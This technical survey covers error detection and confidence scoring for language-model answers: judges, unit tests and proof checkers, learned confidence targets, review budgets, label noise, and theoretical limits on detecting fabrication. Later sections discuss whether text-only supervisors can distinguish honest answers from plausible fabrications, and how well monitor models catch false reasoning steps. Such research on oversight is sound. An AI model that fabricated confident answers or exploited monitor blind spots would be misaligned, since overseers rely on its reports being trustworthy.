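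*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as its judge. The judge rates how well an answer matches the gold answers, from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, and a threshold of 0.5 turns the rating into a verdict. The judge is instructed to ignore its own knowledge, which prevents it from rejecting a correct gold answer because of its own misconceptions, but also from correcting a faulty one. A judge that followed this instruction would have made the same mistake as exact matching, which marked the right answer about Jimmy Connors's Grand Slam titles as wrong.

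A second judge model gave the same rating as the first for 93 of 100 answers, and a different rating but the same verdict for another five. In a separate check of 100 answers, the human and the judge disagreed on fewer than 6%.

Other judges have done much worse. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language-model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. At these rates, if 200 of 1,000 answers were wrong, the checker would flag all 200 wrong answers and about 83 correct ones. The judge would flag about 133 wrong answers and 130 correct ones. The measured accuracies would be similar, 72% with the checker and 74% with the judge, but almost half of the answers the judge flagged would be correct. A detector that separated right from wrong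 answers perfectly would therefore score poorly against the judge's labels.

### Checkers that work at serving time

Grading an answer normally requires someone to have solved the question first, but for some tasks software can check an answer without a solution. If a customer asks for a program that sorts a list, a unit test can run the program on a list and check that the output is in order and contains the same items. A proof checker can verify each step of a formal proof, and a calculator can confirm that 17 × 24 is 408. These checks replace the gold label and are available when the system produces its answer, so a correctness score can be computed at serving time, but only for what the checker tests.

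The calculator can't check whether the question called for multiplying 17 by 24. Unit tests have a similar gap, because a program can pass them all and still fail on an input that nobody tried. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers multiplied the number of tests in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, by 80, measured success rates fell by as much as 28.9%. On another benchmark, MBPP, the original tests accepted 15.3% of base-model programs that extended tests rejected, but inspection found only about half of these programs to be wrong. A program may therefore fail a test because the test is at fault.

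When a company has no tests for a new request at serving time, it may let a language model write them. In one study in the survey, 61.9% of the repair tests that language models wrote were defective and rejected the reference solution. The result of a model-written test is therefore evidence of whether an answer is correct, but can't establish it with certainty.

Proof checkers are stricter. The core of Lean, a widely used proof system, accepts a proof only if it establishes the formal statement. But someone has to translate the original problem into that statement, and Lean doesn't check the translation. If the problem asks for a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the formal statement leaves out "primes", a valid proof of the statement doesn't solve the problem. An audit of five formal benchmarks, which Gupta and Joshi cite, reported 4,833 findings (398 mechanically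 proven), including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove. When software translated ordinary answers into formal statements before proving them, its precision was 84.5%.

### The probability of the gold answer

Exact match only marks an answer right or wrong, while the probability or margin of the correct answer also shows how close the model came. For multiple-choice questions, the software only has to look up the right option's probability. If an option's number takes several tokens, the software adds their log-probabilities, as Lin and colleagues do for up to 160 options.

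For free text, the software can run the reference answer through the model and multiply the token probabilities, but the result depends on how the reference is worded. In the earlier example about Australia's capital, the model gave probabilities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 to three phrasings of "Canberra". If the reference is the first phrasing, the score is 0.30, although the model gave the right answer a total probability of at least 0.45.

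Only one of the two guarantees for the true class probability holds in free text. If the reference answer has a probability above 1/2, so does every token in it, because a product of probabilities can't exceed any of its factors. Greedy decoding will therefore produce exactly that answer. But a very low value no longer guarantees an error, because the model could have given a correct answer in different words.

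### Training a network to predict it

Corbière and colleagues wanted to use the true class probability to predict failures of image classifiers. The top probability is a flawed error signal because it is the largest by definition, so it tends to be high even when the classifier is wrong. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the top probabilities of right and wrong predictions overlapped considerably, while the true class probabilities hardly overlapped.

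Their network ConfidNet, which predicts the true class probability, takes the features that the classifier has already computed and passes them through five layers to produce a number between 0 and 1. For each training image, the target $c^*$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the true class, and training minimises the average squared difference between ConfidNet's output $\hat c$ and $c^*$:

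$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat c_i-c_i^*)^2.$$

The classifier stays fixed. In a second stage, ConfidNet adjusts its own copy of the layers that compute the features, so the original predictions don't change. In one pair of examples, the classifier's top probability was 0.60 for a wrong prediction and 0.82 for a correct one, while ConfidNet's scores were 0.45 and 0.89.

ConfidNet beat the top probability on all six combinations of dataset and classifier. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 92.1%, compared with 91.5% for the top probability. Its AUPR-Error, which averages the share of flagged items that are errors over all levels of recall, was 49.9%, compared with 45.4%. The gains are modest because a network that sees only the image can't recover most of the information in the label.

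The target still helped, since AUPR-Error on CIFAR-10 was about two points lower, at 48.0%, when Corbière and colleagues trained the network on plain labels of right and wrong. Surprisingly, ConfidNet did worse in five of six cases when they trained it on images held out from the classifier's training. Accurate classifiers make few errors, so a small held-out set contains few examples of failure. In their follow-up, *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), making the network deeper didn't improve it.

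### A target with a gap between right and wrong

The true class probability is an imperfect target, because it can be higher for an error than for a correct prediction. The ratio of the gold option's probability to the top probability has a different problem, since it is close to 1 when the classifier narrowly picks the wrong class. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *TCPα*, add a penalty for errors. With $p^*$ for the probability of the true class and $\hat p$ for the top probability, their target is 1 for a correct prediction and

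$$\mathrm{TCP}_\alpha=\frac{p^*}{\hat p+p^*+\alpha}$$

for an error, where $\alpha$ is zero or a positive number.

An error's target is always below $1/(2(1+\alpha))$. The true class has less probability than the predicted one, and $\hat p+p^*$ is at most 1, so $p^*$ is below 1/2. With $\alpha=0.25$, every error has a target below 0.4, and the gap between the targets for correct answers and errors is at least 0.6. Singh and colleagues call this gap a margin, but it is unrelated to the gold margin. The table shows the three targets for four options and $\alpha=0.25$.

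| Prediction | $p^*$ | $\hat p$ | True class probability | Ratio | TCPα |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, but unsure | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Narrow error | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| Clear error | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

Only the targets have this gap. The network has to estimate them without the label, so its outputs for right and wrong predictions can overlap.

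Singh and colleagues tested the targets on a classifier that identifies ragas, the melodic frameworks of Indian classical music, from 30-second recordings. The classifier makes about one error for every eight correct predictions, so they also tried balanced training, in which 20 of every 64 examples are errors. The table gives AUROC, then AUPR-Error, both in percent.

| Score | Plain training | Balanced training |
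|---|---|---|
| Top probability (no extra network) | 83.6 / 50.6 | – |
| Trained on true class probability | 85.1 / 25.4 | 97.4 / 83.1 |
| Trained on the ratio | 81.7 / 32.6 | 92.7 / 76.0 |
| Trained on TCPα | 91.3 / 74.3 | 99.5 / 96.0 |

TCPα did best under both schemes, but for the true class probability, balancing the examples mattered far more than changing the target. Without balancing, the network trained to predict the true class probability had a lower AUPR-Error than the top probability alone. Singh and colleagues chose α and the balance by comparing results on this dataset, which probably inflates the last figure. They then used the same settings to detect vocal ornaments, where AUROC was 95.8% for TCPα, 92.3% for the true class probability and 77.1% for the top probability.

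The network trained on ragas did worse than the top probability on recordings from another collection, with an AUROC of 62.6% compared with 80.6%. Retraining the network with 5% of the new collection's labelled training examples raised its AUROC to 98.2%. A learned score may therefore need new labels when its input changes.

### Errors caught and errors released

If every answer in a test set has a correctness label, researchers can count how many errors a detector would catch. Suppose a company can review 5% of its answers, which is its *review budget*, and sends reviewers the answers with the lowest confidence scores. Gulati and Wunder define *error recall* as the share of all errors that reach the reviewers, and *residual risk* as the error rate among the answers released without review.

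In the earlier example of 1,000 answers with 200 errors, the company reviews 50 answers, and 40 of them are wrong. Recall is 40/200, or 20%. Of the 950 answers that go straight to customers, 160 are wrong, so residual risk is 160/950, or 16.8%. Reviewing 50 answers at random would catch 10 errors on average and leave a residual risk of 20%. With a perfect detector, all 50 reviewed answers would be wrong, for a recall of 25% and a residual risk of 15.8%. The other 150 errors would still reach customers because the company can review only 50 answers.

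In general, let $N$ answers contain $W$ errors, and let $M$ reviews catch $C$ of them. Then recall is $R=C/W$ and residual risk is $\varrho=(W-C)/(N-M)$. Write $\pi_0=W/N$ for the overall error rate and $b=M/N$ for the budget. Replacing $C$ with $RW$ and dividing the top and bottom by $N$ gives

$$\varrho=\pi_0\,\frac{1-R}{1-b}.$$

In the example, residual risk is 0.2 × 0.8/0.95, or 16.8%. For a given test set and budget, recall and residual risk determine each other, so a paper that reports improvements in both is reporting the same improvement twice. A gain in recall lowers residual risk more when more of the answers are wrong. At a 5% budget, raising recall by 10 percentage points lowers residual risk by 2.1 points if 20% of answers are wrong, but by only 0.5 points if 5% are.

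Often several answers have the same score, but there are only enough reviews left for some of them. Gulati and Wunder then compute the expected result of choosing among the tied answers at random. If ten reviews remain for 30 tied answers, 12 of them wrong, the expected number of errors found is 10 × 12/30, or four. Otherwise the result would depend on the order in which the software stored the answers.

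### What AUROC averages

AUROC is also related to recall. The five answers from the earlier AUROC example, ordered from lowest score to highest, are wrong (0.3), correct (0.6), wrong (0.7), correct (0.8) and correct (0.9). Reviewing the first one or two answers catches one of the two errors, and reviewing three or more catches both. Recall after reviewing one to five answers is therefore 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, which averages 0.8.

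To find the general formula, count how often each error contributes to this average. An error at position $r$ is among the reviewed answers for every budget from $r$ to $N$, which is $N-r+1$ budgets. This number also equals one for the error itself, plus the number of correct answers after it, plus the number of errors after it. Now add these up over all $W$ errors:

- The errors themselves contribute $W$.
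- The correct answers after them contribute $W(N-W)\times\mathrm{AUROC}$, because AUROC is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher.
- The other errors contribute $W(W-1)/2$, because in each pair of errors one comes after the other.

Dividing the total by $NW$ gives the average recall:

$$\bar R=\frac{\pi_0}{2}+(1-\pi_0)\,\mathrm{AUROC}+\frac{1}{2N}.$$

For the five answers, this is 0.2 + 0.6 × 5/6 + 0.1, or 0.8. The last term is negligible in a large test set. For a given error rate, a higher AUROC therefore means a higher average recall across all budgets from 0% to 100%. This average gives an 80% budget as much weight as a 5% one, though few companies could review 80% of their answers.

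Two detectors can have the same AUROC and perform very differently in use. Suppose detector A ranks the same 1,000 answers with 50 errors at the bottom and the other 950 answers in random order. Detector B ranks them with 200 correct answers at the top and the other 800 in random order. Both have an AUROC of 0.625. If the company reviews the 50 lowest-ranked answers, A catches 50 errors, while B catches 12.5 on average. Recall is 25% for A and about 6% for B, and residual risk is 15.8% for A and 19.7% for B. B would be the better choice if the company wanted to release 200 answers that were sure to be right.

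Gulati and Wunder's calculations leave out responses that reached the length limit before giving a final answer. For one model on MATH, this removed 534 of 5,000 test responses. The error rate among the rest was 49.4%. Counting the unfinished responses as wrong would have raised it to 54.8%.

### What faulty labels do to the grade

Every figure above assumes that the labels are right. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, exact matching marked 14 of one model's 100 answers wrong and 12 of the other's. Manual inspection found that four of the 14 and three of the 12 were correct, and that one question, counted as an error for both models, was disputed. Correcting the labels and excluding that question raised measured accuracy from 86% to 90.9% for the first model and from 88% to 91.9% for the second. The inspection covered only answers that exact matching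 had rejected, so it could not find wrong answers that had been marked correct.

Labeling mistakes that change accuracy by only a few points make up a much larger share of the apparent errors. More than a quarter of the first model's apparent errors were correct answers. Suppose that, in the example with 1,000 answers, the labels also mark 50 correct, high-scoring answers as wrong. The detector still catches 40 errors, but the test set now seems to contain 250. Although the detector handled those 50 answers properly, its measured recall drops from 20% to 16%, and its measured residual risk rises from 16.8% to 22.1%.

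The frequency of faulty labels is hard to estimate because researchers tend to look for them where they expect them. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions and flagged 1,140 on which the majority of models disagreed with the gold label. An automated checker with access to search examined 998 of the flagged questions, confirmed 238 label errors (23.8% of those checked) and found 653 labels to be right. Neither the 23.8% nor 238 divided by 48,662 gives the benchmarks' error rate, because the check didn't cover questions where the models agreed with the label, and some of those labels may also be wrong.

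Software that fails to find the answer in a response can distort a score more than a faulty gold label can. One of the eight benchmarks cut off each response at the first line break. One model began its reasoning with a line break, so it returned nothing and got no credit. Fixing the cutoff and removing the reasoning before extracting the answer raised the model's score by 85.9 percentage points.

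Label errors also affect comparisons between detectors. If a fraction $q$ of the answers labelled wrong are correct answers picked at random, a detector with a true AUROC of $A$ has a measured AUROC of $(1-q)A+q/2$. With $q=0.2$, a true AUROC of 0.95 becomes 0.86, and 0.60 becomes 0.58. The better detector's AUROC falls much more but stays higher. Label errors can reverse the order, other than by chance, only if they are related to the scores.

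Response length is one such link. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* warns that it can bias both the confidence score and the correctness label. For example, if a comparison rule tends to reject long answers, any detector that gives long answers low confidence gets too high a grade. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that researchers could improve a method's ranking just by choosing a comparison rule that favors it.

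Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, measured how much the ranking of confidence scores can change with the labels. They had people label four models' answers to 300 questions, ranked seven scores by AUROC, and repeated the ranking with automated labels. For one model's answers to trivia questions, the best score according to the human labels ranked 1.5 on average with good automated judges, but 6.3 with bad ones. The worst score according to the human labels, an entropy, ranked 1.3 with the bad judges. People don't always agree either. On ambiguous questions, the agreement between two annotators was 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

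Ilia and Aziz also surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation. Of these, 61 used automated labels, and only 14 of the 61 checked the labels against human judgement.

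## Theory: what the observed text can reveal about correctness

Better labels and more training data can improve a confidence score only up to a limit, which depends on what the detector observes. Dey and colleagues write $Z$ for everything a score can use at serving time. $Z$ might be just the four option probabilities of a multiple-choice question, or it might include the prompt, the answer and the model's hidden states. Let $Y$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The best possible score is

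$$m^*(Z)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid Z],$$

which is the probability of being correct given everything observed.

### Same observations, same score

Suppose a user asks an assistant who the chief executive of a certain company is, once on Monday and again on Friday. The company replaces its chief executive on Wednesday, and the assistant has no access to the date or the web. With greedy decoding, the model gives the same name both times, with the same token probabilities and activations. The answer is right on Monday and wrong on Friday, but any score computed from $Z$ must be the same on both days.

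If that score is $s$, its squared error is $(1-s)^2$ on Monday and $s^2$ on Friday. The average is lowest at $s=0.5$, where it is 0.25, and training cannot reduce it further. A news report from Thursday would separate the two cases by making the observations differ.

Dey and colleagues measure a score by its squared risk, $L(s)=\mathbb{E}[(Y-s(Z))^2]$, and no function of $Z$ has a lower squared risk than $m^*$. The score $m^*$ is also the best one for choosing which answers to review when only a limited number can be reviewed. The expected number of errors among the reviewed answers is the sum of their values of $1-m^*(Z)$, so reviewing the answers with the lowest $m^*(Z)$ catches the most errors on average. The same limit applies to any rule that a running system enforces using $Z$.

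How strict the limit is depends on $Z$. If $Z$ is only the four option probabilities 0.85, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01, then $m^*$ is the share of answers with those four probabilities that are correct. If $Z$ includes the text of the question and answer, and the question has one settled answer, then $m^*$ is 0 or 1 because the text determines whether the answer is right. But computing $m^*$ then requires knowing the correct answer. A detector can therefore fail because $Z$ lacks the necessary information or because nobody knows how to use the information it contains.

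A fixed model computes its probabilities and activations from the prompt and the text so far, so two outputs with the same complete text have the same probabilities and activations. Adding these values to $Z$ therefore gives no information that the full text and the model's weights don't already determine. It can still help a great deal in practice, because a simple probe may detect a pattern in the activations that would be hard to work out from the words.

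The internal numbers do add information if the observer can't see all the text, for example because the operator hides the model's instructions or part of its reasoning. In *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2025) study whether different sequences of internal states can lead to the same output. If they can, a user can't determine the state from the conversation.

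### Noise, hidden information and mapping error

Many detectors reduce $Z$ to a single number $P$, such as an average token probability. An operator can then recalibrate the number by applying a function $\tau$ to it, but two answers with the same $P$ will still get the same score. Dey and colleagues split the squared risk of the recalibrated score into three parts:

$$L(\tau(P))=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid Z)]}_{N}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(m^*(Z)\mid P)]}_{I}+\mathbb{E}\big[(\tau(P)-q(P))^2\big].$$

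The outcome noise $N$ is the uncertainty that remains after using all of $Z$. The hidden information $I$ measures how much the chance of being correct, given $Z$, varies among answers with the same $P$. The mapping error compares the score's value with $q(P)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid P]$, the share of correct answers among those with that $P$. Recalibration can change only the mapping error.

If the earlier model, whose errors all confuse minutes with hours, scored every answer 0.9 instead of 0.8, it would still be right 80% of the time, and its squared risk would be $0.8\times0.1^2+0.2\times0.9^2=0.17$. Changing every score to 0.8 would calibrate the scores and lower the risk to $0.8\times0.2^2+0.2\times0.8^2=0.16$. The improvement of 0.01 is the mapping error, $(0.9-0.8)^2$.

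The remaining 0.16 could be noise, hidden information or both. If $Z$ shows which questions need a unit conversion, and the model gets exactly those wrong, the errors are fully predictable and the whole 0.16 is hidden information. If $Z$ contains only the constant score, the whole 0.16 is noise.

In an intermediate case, a quarter of the questions need a conversion, and the model gets 80% of those wrong and all the others right. Overall accuracy is still 80%. The best score is 0.2 for conversions and 1 for everything else, so the noise is $0.25\times0.2\times0.8=0.04$ and the hidden information is 0.12.

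| Observations in $Z$ | $N$ | $I$ | Lowest possible risk using $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the constant score | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Question type, which partly predicts the errors | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Question type, which fully predicts the errors | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |

Further observations may therefore remove some outcome noise, so not all of it comes from chance in the world. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) tries to separate uncertainty due to lack of knowledge from uncertainty inherent in the text, using a much larger model as a substitute for the truth. Small linear probes on a model's embeddings accurately predicted where the larger model would be more confident about the next token, even in kinds of text the probes hadn't been trained on. But the larger model can be confidently wrong, so these probes don't detect errors directly.

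Recalibration can also leave some error if it must preserve the order of the scores. Suppose three equally common groups of answers score 0, 0.5 and 1, and graders give them 0, 1 and 0.5 (half credit). Each score identifies its group, so an unrestricted $\tau$ could reproduce all three grades. The best function that never reverses the order gives the last two groups the same value, 0.75. This leaves a squared risk of 1/24, or about 0.04, even though $N$ and $I$ are both zero.

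Dey and colleagues measured how much a single score leaves out by testing four models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on 3,270 yes/no questions (BoolQ) and 1,172 science questions (ARC Challenge). Their $P$ was the normalised probability of the chosen option. They compared a predictor that also used hidden states with an order-preserving function of $P$ fitted to that predictor's outputs. The predictor that used hidden states had a lower squared risk, by 0.012 to 0.017 for all four models on BoolQ and by 0.010 for one model on ARC.

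Whether hidden states were responsible is less clear. Using them clearly lowered the risk in two of eight comparisons, by 0.008 and 0.011, relative to a predictor that used all the option probabilities and the identity of the chosen option. The other six comparisons were inconclusive. Dey and colleagues caution that a richer predictor can perform better because its task is easier to learn, even if $P$ contains the same information. They propose a separate test for predictable errors that remain after recalibration, but it needs labelled answers.

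### Mason and Anand's two theorems

In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) use an argument about identical observations to make a much broader claim, that a supervisor who sees only a model's text can't reliably tell honest answers from plausible fabrications.

Mason and Anand give the example of a question about what a 2021 study by a Dr. Yamamoto concluded about mitochondrial decay. In world A the study exists, and the honest response is to give its conclusion. In world B neither the researcher nor the study exists, and the honest response is to decline. Mason and Anand assume that the model's response probabilities depend only on the question. They call the model honest with margin $\varepsilon$ if it gives the correct response with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ in world A and declines with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ in world B.

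Their first theorem is that no such model can be honest in both worlds if $\varepsilon<0.5$. The question is the same in both, so the model gives each response the same probability in both. To satisfy both requirements, the two probabilities would have to add up to at least $2(1-\varepsilon)$, which is more than 1. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the sum would be at least 1.8.

The proof of this theorem assumes only that the model can't access any information about which world it is in. It doesn't involve an observer, though Mason and Anand present the theorem as a limit of text-only observation. Even if the model also exported the entropy at every token, the theorem would still hold, because the same question and weights would produce the same entropies in both worlds.

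The theorem may not apply to real models, because if the study existed, the training data would probably contain traces of it and the weights would be different. The text and the entropies could then differ between the worlds. A system that searches for the study before responding can also behave differently in each world. Mason and Anand accept that retrieval makes this possible, and their second theorem concerns whether training could produce such behaviour.

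In the second theorem, a supervisor with a limited checking budget rewards the model's responses. If checking a response would exceed the budget, the supervisor sees only the question and the response. If the same response can't be checked in either world, the supervisor sees the same thing in both and gives the same reward. Mason and Anand conclude that no learning algorithm can make the model give that response in world A and decline in world B.

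What the supervisor observes matters, but the theorem assumes that the supervisor's observations are identical in the two cases. It doesn't prove that seeing only text makes them identical. Giving the supervisor entropy values as well would help only if those values differed between the cases, which the theorem can't establish.

The conclusion is also stronger than the proof. Mason and Anand used Lean to verify that identical observations produce identical training updates, but they argue only informally that the model therefore can't learn to behave differently. In practice, an update also depends on the documents the model retrieved, which can differ between the worlds. The model might also learn to decline when a search finds nothing by training on questions whose answers are easy to check.

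According to a related lemma, if each judge in a chain receives only the previous judge's output, a later judge can't recover a distinction that an earlier one lost. Mason and Anand exclude systems in which a second judge reads the original response.

Despite these results, a judge can still catch errors in text. A judge that knows the capital of Australia can reject "Sydney" without seeing any probabilities. The theorems apply to pairs of cases that look the same, and they don't establish how common such pairs are.

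### What Mason and Anand measured

Mason and Anand also asked models from four families how confident they were in their answers. The AUC (the same measure as AUROC) for this self-reported confidence was between 0.28 and 0.36, so the models tended to report higher confidence when they were fabricating. The paper gives no sample size or confidence intervals for these figures. If they are right, they are evidence against the claim that text has no reliable signal, because reversing the score would give an AUC of 0.64 to 0.72.

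The test of token entropy used 200 questions, which were put to each of four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Half the questions had factual answers. The rest were unanswerable, such as questions about invented people or future events. Entropy had an AUC of 0.757 over the 800 responses, while none of the text features tested, such as response length, exceeded 0.70.

However, the 0.757 measures how well entropy separated answerable from unanswerable questions, not correct from incorrect responses. For an unanswerable question, an honest refusal and an invented answer fell into the same class. The paper is also inconsistent about whether fabrications have high or low entropy. According to one figure caption, plausible fabrications have high entropy, but according to another, fabricated responses have lower entropy than answers to knowable questions. An operator would need to know whether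 to review high-entropy or low-entropy responses.

Their results for a fixed review budget are closer to error detection. Without review, 75.8% of responses were correct. The table shows accuracy after some responses are reviewed and refusals replace the fabrications found.

| Responses chosen by | 10% reviewed | 20% reviewed | 30% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 79.2% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| Token entropy | 81.7% | 86.7% | 90.2% |

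If we count each gain in accuracy as a caught error, entropy caught about 24% of the errors at a 10% budget and length caught about 14%. At 30%, entropy caught about 60% and length about 49%. Entropy did better at every budget, but length alone caught many of the errors. Half the questions were unanswerable by design, so Mason and Anand warn that thresholds chosen on this set won't transfer directly to other uses.

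They argue that ordinary training ties entropy to correctness, because a model that is very sure of wrong tokens predicts worse. But training rewards a model for predicting text even when the text is false, and their own results include exceptions. Fabricated citations had lower entropy than real ones because a model can easily imitate the format. Honest refusals also had low entropy, so they looked like confident correct answers.

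### Learning from true statements alone

Another theoretical limit concerns how a detector learns. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, consider a list of possible worlds, each defined by the set of statements true in it. The list may be infinite, as long as its entries can be numbered. One world on the list, $K$, is the real one. The set $G$ contains every statement the language model can produce, and the model hallucinates if any of them is outside $K$.

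The detector receives true statements one at a time, in an order chosen by an adversary, and every true statement appears eventually. At each step, the detector can check whether particular statements belong to particular worlds on the list and whether the model produces them, and then it outputs a verdict on the model. It succeeds if its verdicts are all correct from some point on, even if nobody can tell when that point has come.

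Karbasi and colleagues prove that a successful detector exists for a list of candidate worlds exactly when some procedure can identify the real world from the same examples, a problem E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967. Anyone who has identified the real world can check the model's statements against it. Conversely, a successful detector can be used to identify the real world. The procedure goes through the candidates in order, discards any that lack a true statement already seen, and runs the detector on the rest as if each were a language model's output. The detector eventually flags every candidate that contains a false statement, so the first candidate to pass both checks is eventually the real world.

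A catalogue of numbered items shows how detection can fail. The catalogue may contain only item 1, only items 1 and 2, and so on, or it may contain every numbered item. The language model claims that every item exists. The adversary repeats "item 1 exists" until the detector reports a hallucination. The detector must eventually do so, because item 1 may be the only item. The adversary then adds "item 2 exists" and repeats both statements until the detector reports a hallucination again. If the adversary keeps adding items this way forever, every item appears and the language model was right, but the detector has reported hallucinations infinitely often.

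Karbasi and colleagues use a different example, in which world $i$ contains the multiples of $i$, and state that no detector works for this list. This appears to be a mistake. The smallest number in world $i$ is $i$, so once it has appeared, the smallest number seen so far identifies the world. Detection is then possible by their own theorem. The error affects only the example, not the proof.

Labelled false statements remove the difficulty. The detector reports a hallucination if the model produces any statement that has appeared with the label "false", and otherwise reports none. If every statement eventually appears with a correct label, the detector eventually gives the right verdict for every list. But it wrongly clears a hallucinating model until one of the model's false statements appears with its label, and the theorem doesn't limit how long that takes.

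Unlike ordinary error detection, this setting has no prompts, and the detector judges the model as a whole, so one false statement counts the same as a million. The impossibility result therefore doesn't rule out a score that ranks most wrong answers below most right ones. It also doesn't apply to probes trained on answers labelled as wrong, because it assumes the detector has no negative examples. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled false statements a detector needs, whether noisy labels are enough, and whether it is easier to detect that hallucinations exceed a certain frequency.

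### Estimating accuracy on new data without labels

A detector trained on many labels may still face questions unlike those it learned from. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) studied whether a classifier's accuracy on new data can be estimated without labelling any of it. They assume we know everything about the old inputs and labels, and how often each input occurs in the new data. They prove that this knowledge determines an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if further assumptions fix $p_t(y\mid x)$, the probability of each label given a new input.

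The same reasoning applies to confidence scores. Suppose an operator has labelled 1,000 old answers:

| | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 600 | 200 |
| Wrong | 50 | 150 |

Of the old answers, 65% have a high score, but only 50% of the new, unlabelled answers do. One assumption is *covariate shift*, meaning that the mix of scores has changed but each score is as reliable as before. Under this assumption, high-scoring answers are still right 92% of the time and low-scoring ones 57%, so accuracy on the new data is about 75%.

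The alternative is to assume *label shift*, which means that the share of correct answers has changed but right and wrong answers each still get high scores as often as before. Right answers get high scores 75% of the time and wrong ones 25%, so if high and low scores are evenly split, accuracy must be 50%. The new scores are the same under both assumptions, so we can't calculate from them whether accuracy is 75% or 50%.

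A probe doesn't solve the problem without labels from the new data. Dey and colleagues construct two populations in which both the score and the probe's prediction are always 0.5. In one version, 30% of answers are correct in the first population and 70% in the second. The best single estimate for both populations is 0.5, which is off by 0.2 in each and adds 0.04 to the squared risk.

Garg and colleagues don't rule out useful estimates under suitable assumptions, and they propose a method, *average thresholded confidence*, that often works. The method sets a threshold so that the share of old answers scoring below it equals the old error rate. If 20% of old answers are wrong and 20% score below 0.6, the threshold is 0.6. If 30% of new answers score below 0.6, the estimated error rate is 30%.

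In tests on image and text classifiers, a version based on entropy was off by an average of 0.8 percentage points on natural variants of ImageNet, a large set of photographs. On images from subgroups absent from the training data, it was off by 6.6 to 18.3 points, depending on the dataset. The method still beat the alternatives there, but an operator couldn't have told from the estimates alone that they had become less reliable.

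Estimating accuracy is a different problem from ranking answers. Under both assumptions in the example, high-scoring answers are right more often than low-scoring ones (92% against 57%, or 75% against 25%). Reviewing the low-scoring answers would therefore still help, though a different kind of shift could make them right more often than the high-scoring ones. Labelling a random sample of 100 of the new answers would give an accuracy estimate with a standard error of at most five percentage points, enough to tell 75% from 50%.

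## Controlled experiments: what a monitor gains from being given the answer

Researchers can measure how much a detector gains from the correct answer by running it on the same outputs with and without that answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) does this with monitors, language models that read another model's written reasoning and report errors in it. Evaluations often give monitors the answer, so the results of these evaluations may not carry over to a deployed system that lacks it.

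### Two labels for each solution

The questions came from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions. Yeadon and colleagues kept text-only questions that had one exact answer and needed several steps of reasoning. They reviewed 99 of these closely and judged 16 of the reference answers to be incorrect or physically defective. They set nine questions aside for a pilot and dropped 11 others, for example because more than one answer was defensible. That left 79 questions, and the monitors received a corrected reference answer for 14 of them.

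GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every question in numbered steps, giving 237 solutions with no planted errors. Each solution has one label for whether the final answer is correct and another for the first false step, if there is one. A false claim counts even if the model later corrects it, but an omitted proof or an abandoned approach doesn't.

Of the 237 solutions, 130 have a correct answer and no false step, and 83 have a wrong answer. The other 24 reach the correct answer despite a false step, so checking only the final answer would not reveal the error.

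Two language models labelled all the solutions through a structured debate, and physicists labelled 174 of them. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing who had proposed each label. The physicists and the models agreed on whether the final answer was correct in 95.6% of cases, and on whether there was a false step in 79.3%. When both named a first false step, they chose the same one only 51.4% of the time. The labels for final answers are therefore much more reliable than those for steps.

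### Five ways to run the same monitors

Eight monitors took part, from the fairly weak Qwen3-32B to the frontier model Fable 5. For each solution, a monitor reported whether it contained an error, which step came first, and how probable an error was. There were four main conditions:

- **No reference:** The monitor sees only the question and the solution.
- **Unverified answer:** It also sees the correct answer, but the prompt warns that this answer may be wrong.
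- **Certified answer:** The prompt describes the same answer as known to be correct, and warns that a correct answer can still follow a false step.
- **Answer revealed later:** The monitor judges the solution without a reference, then sees the certified answer and may revise its verdict.

In a fifth condition, described below, the monitor reads one step at a time.

The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions that the monitor flags and the share of clean solutions that it passes. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0.5. Recall alone would be misleading. Without a reference, DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 97.2% of the flawed solutions but passed only 7.8% of the clean ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.525.

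| Condition | Balanced accuracy | First false step found |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time, no reference | 0.614 | 19.6% |
| No reference | 0.637 | 26.1% |
| Unverified answer | 0.712 | 29.1% |
| Certified answer | 0.796 | 37.9% |
| Answer revealed later | 0.783 | 41.8% |
| Rule that only compares answers | 0.888 | 0% |

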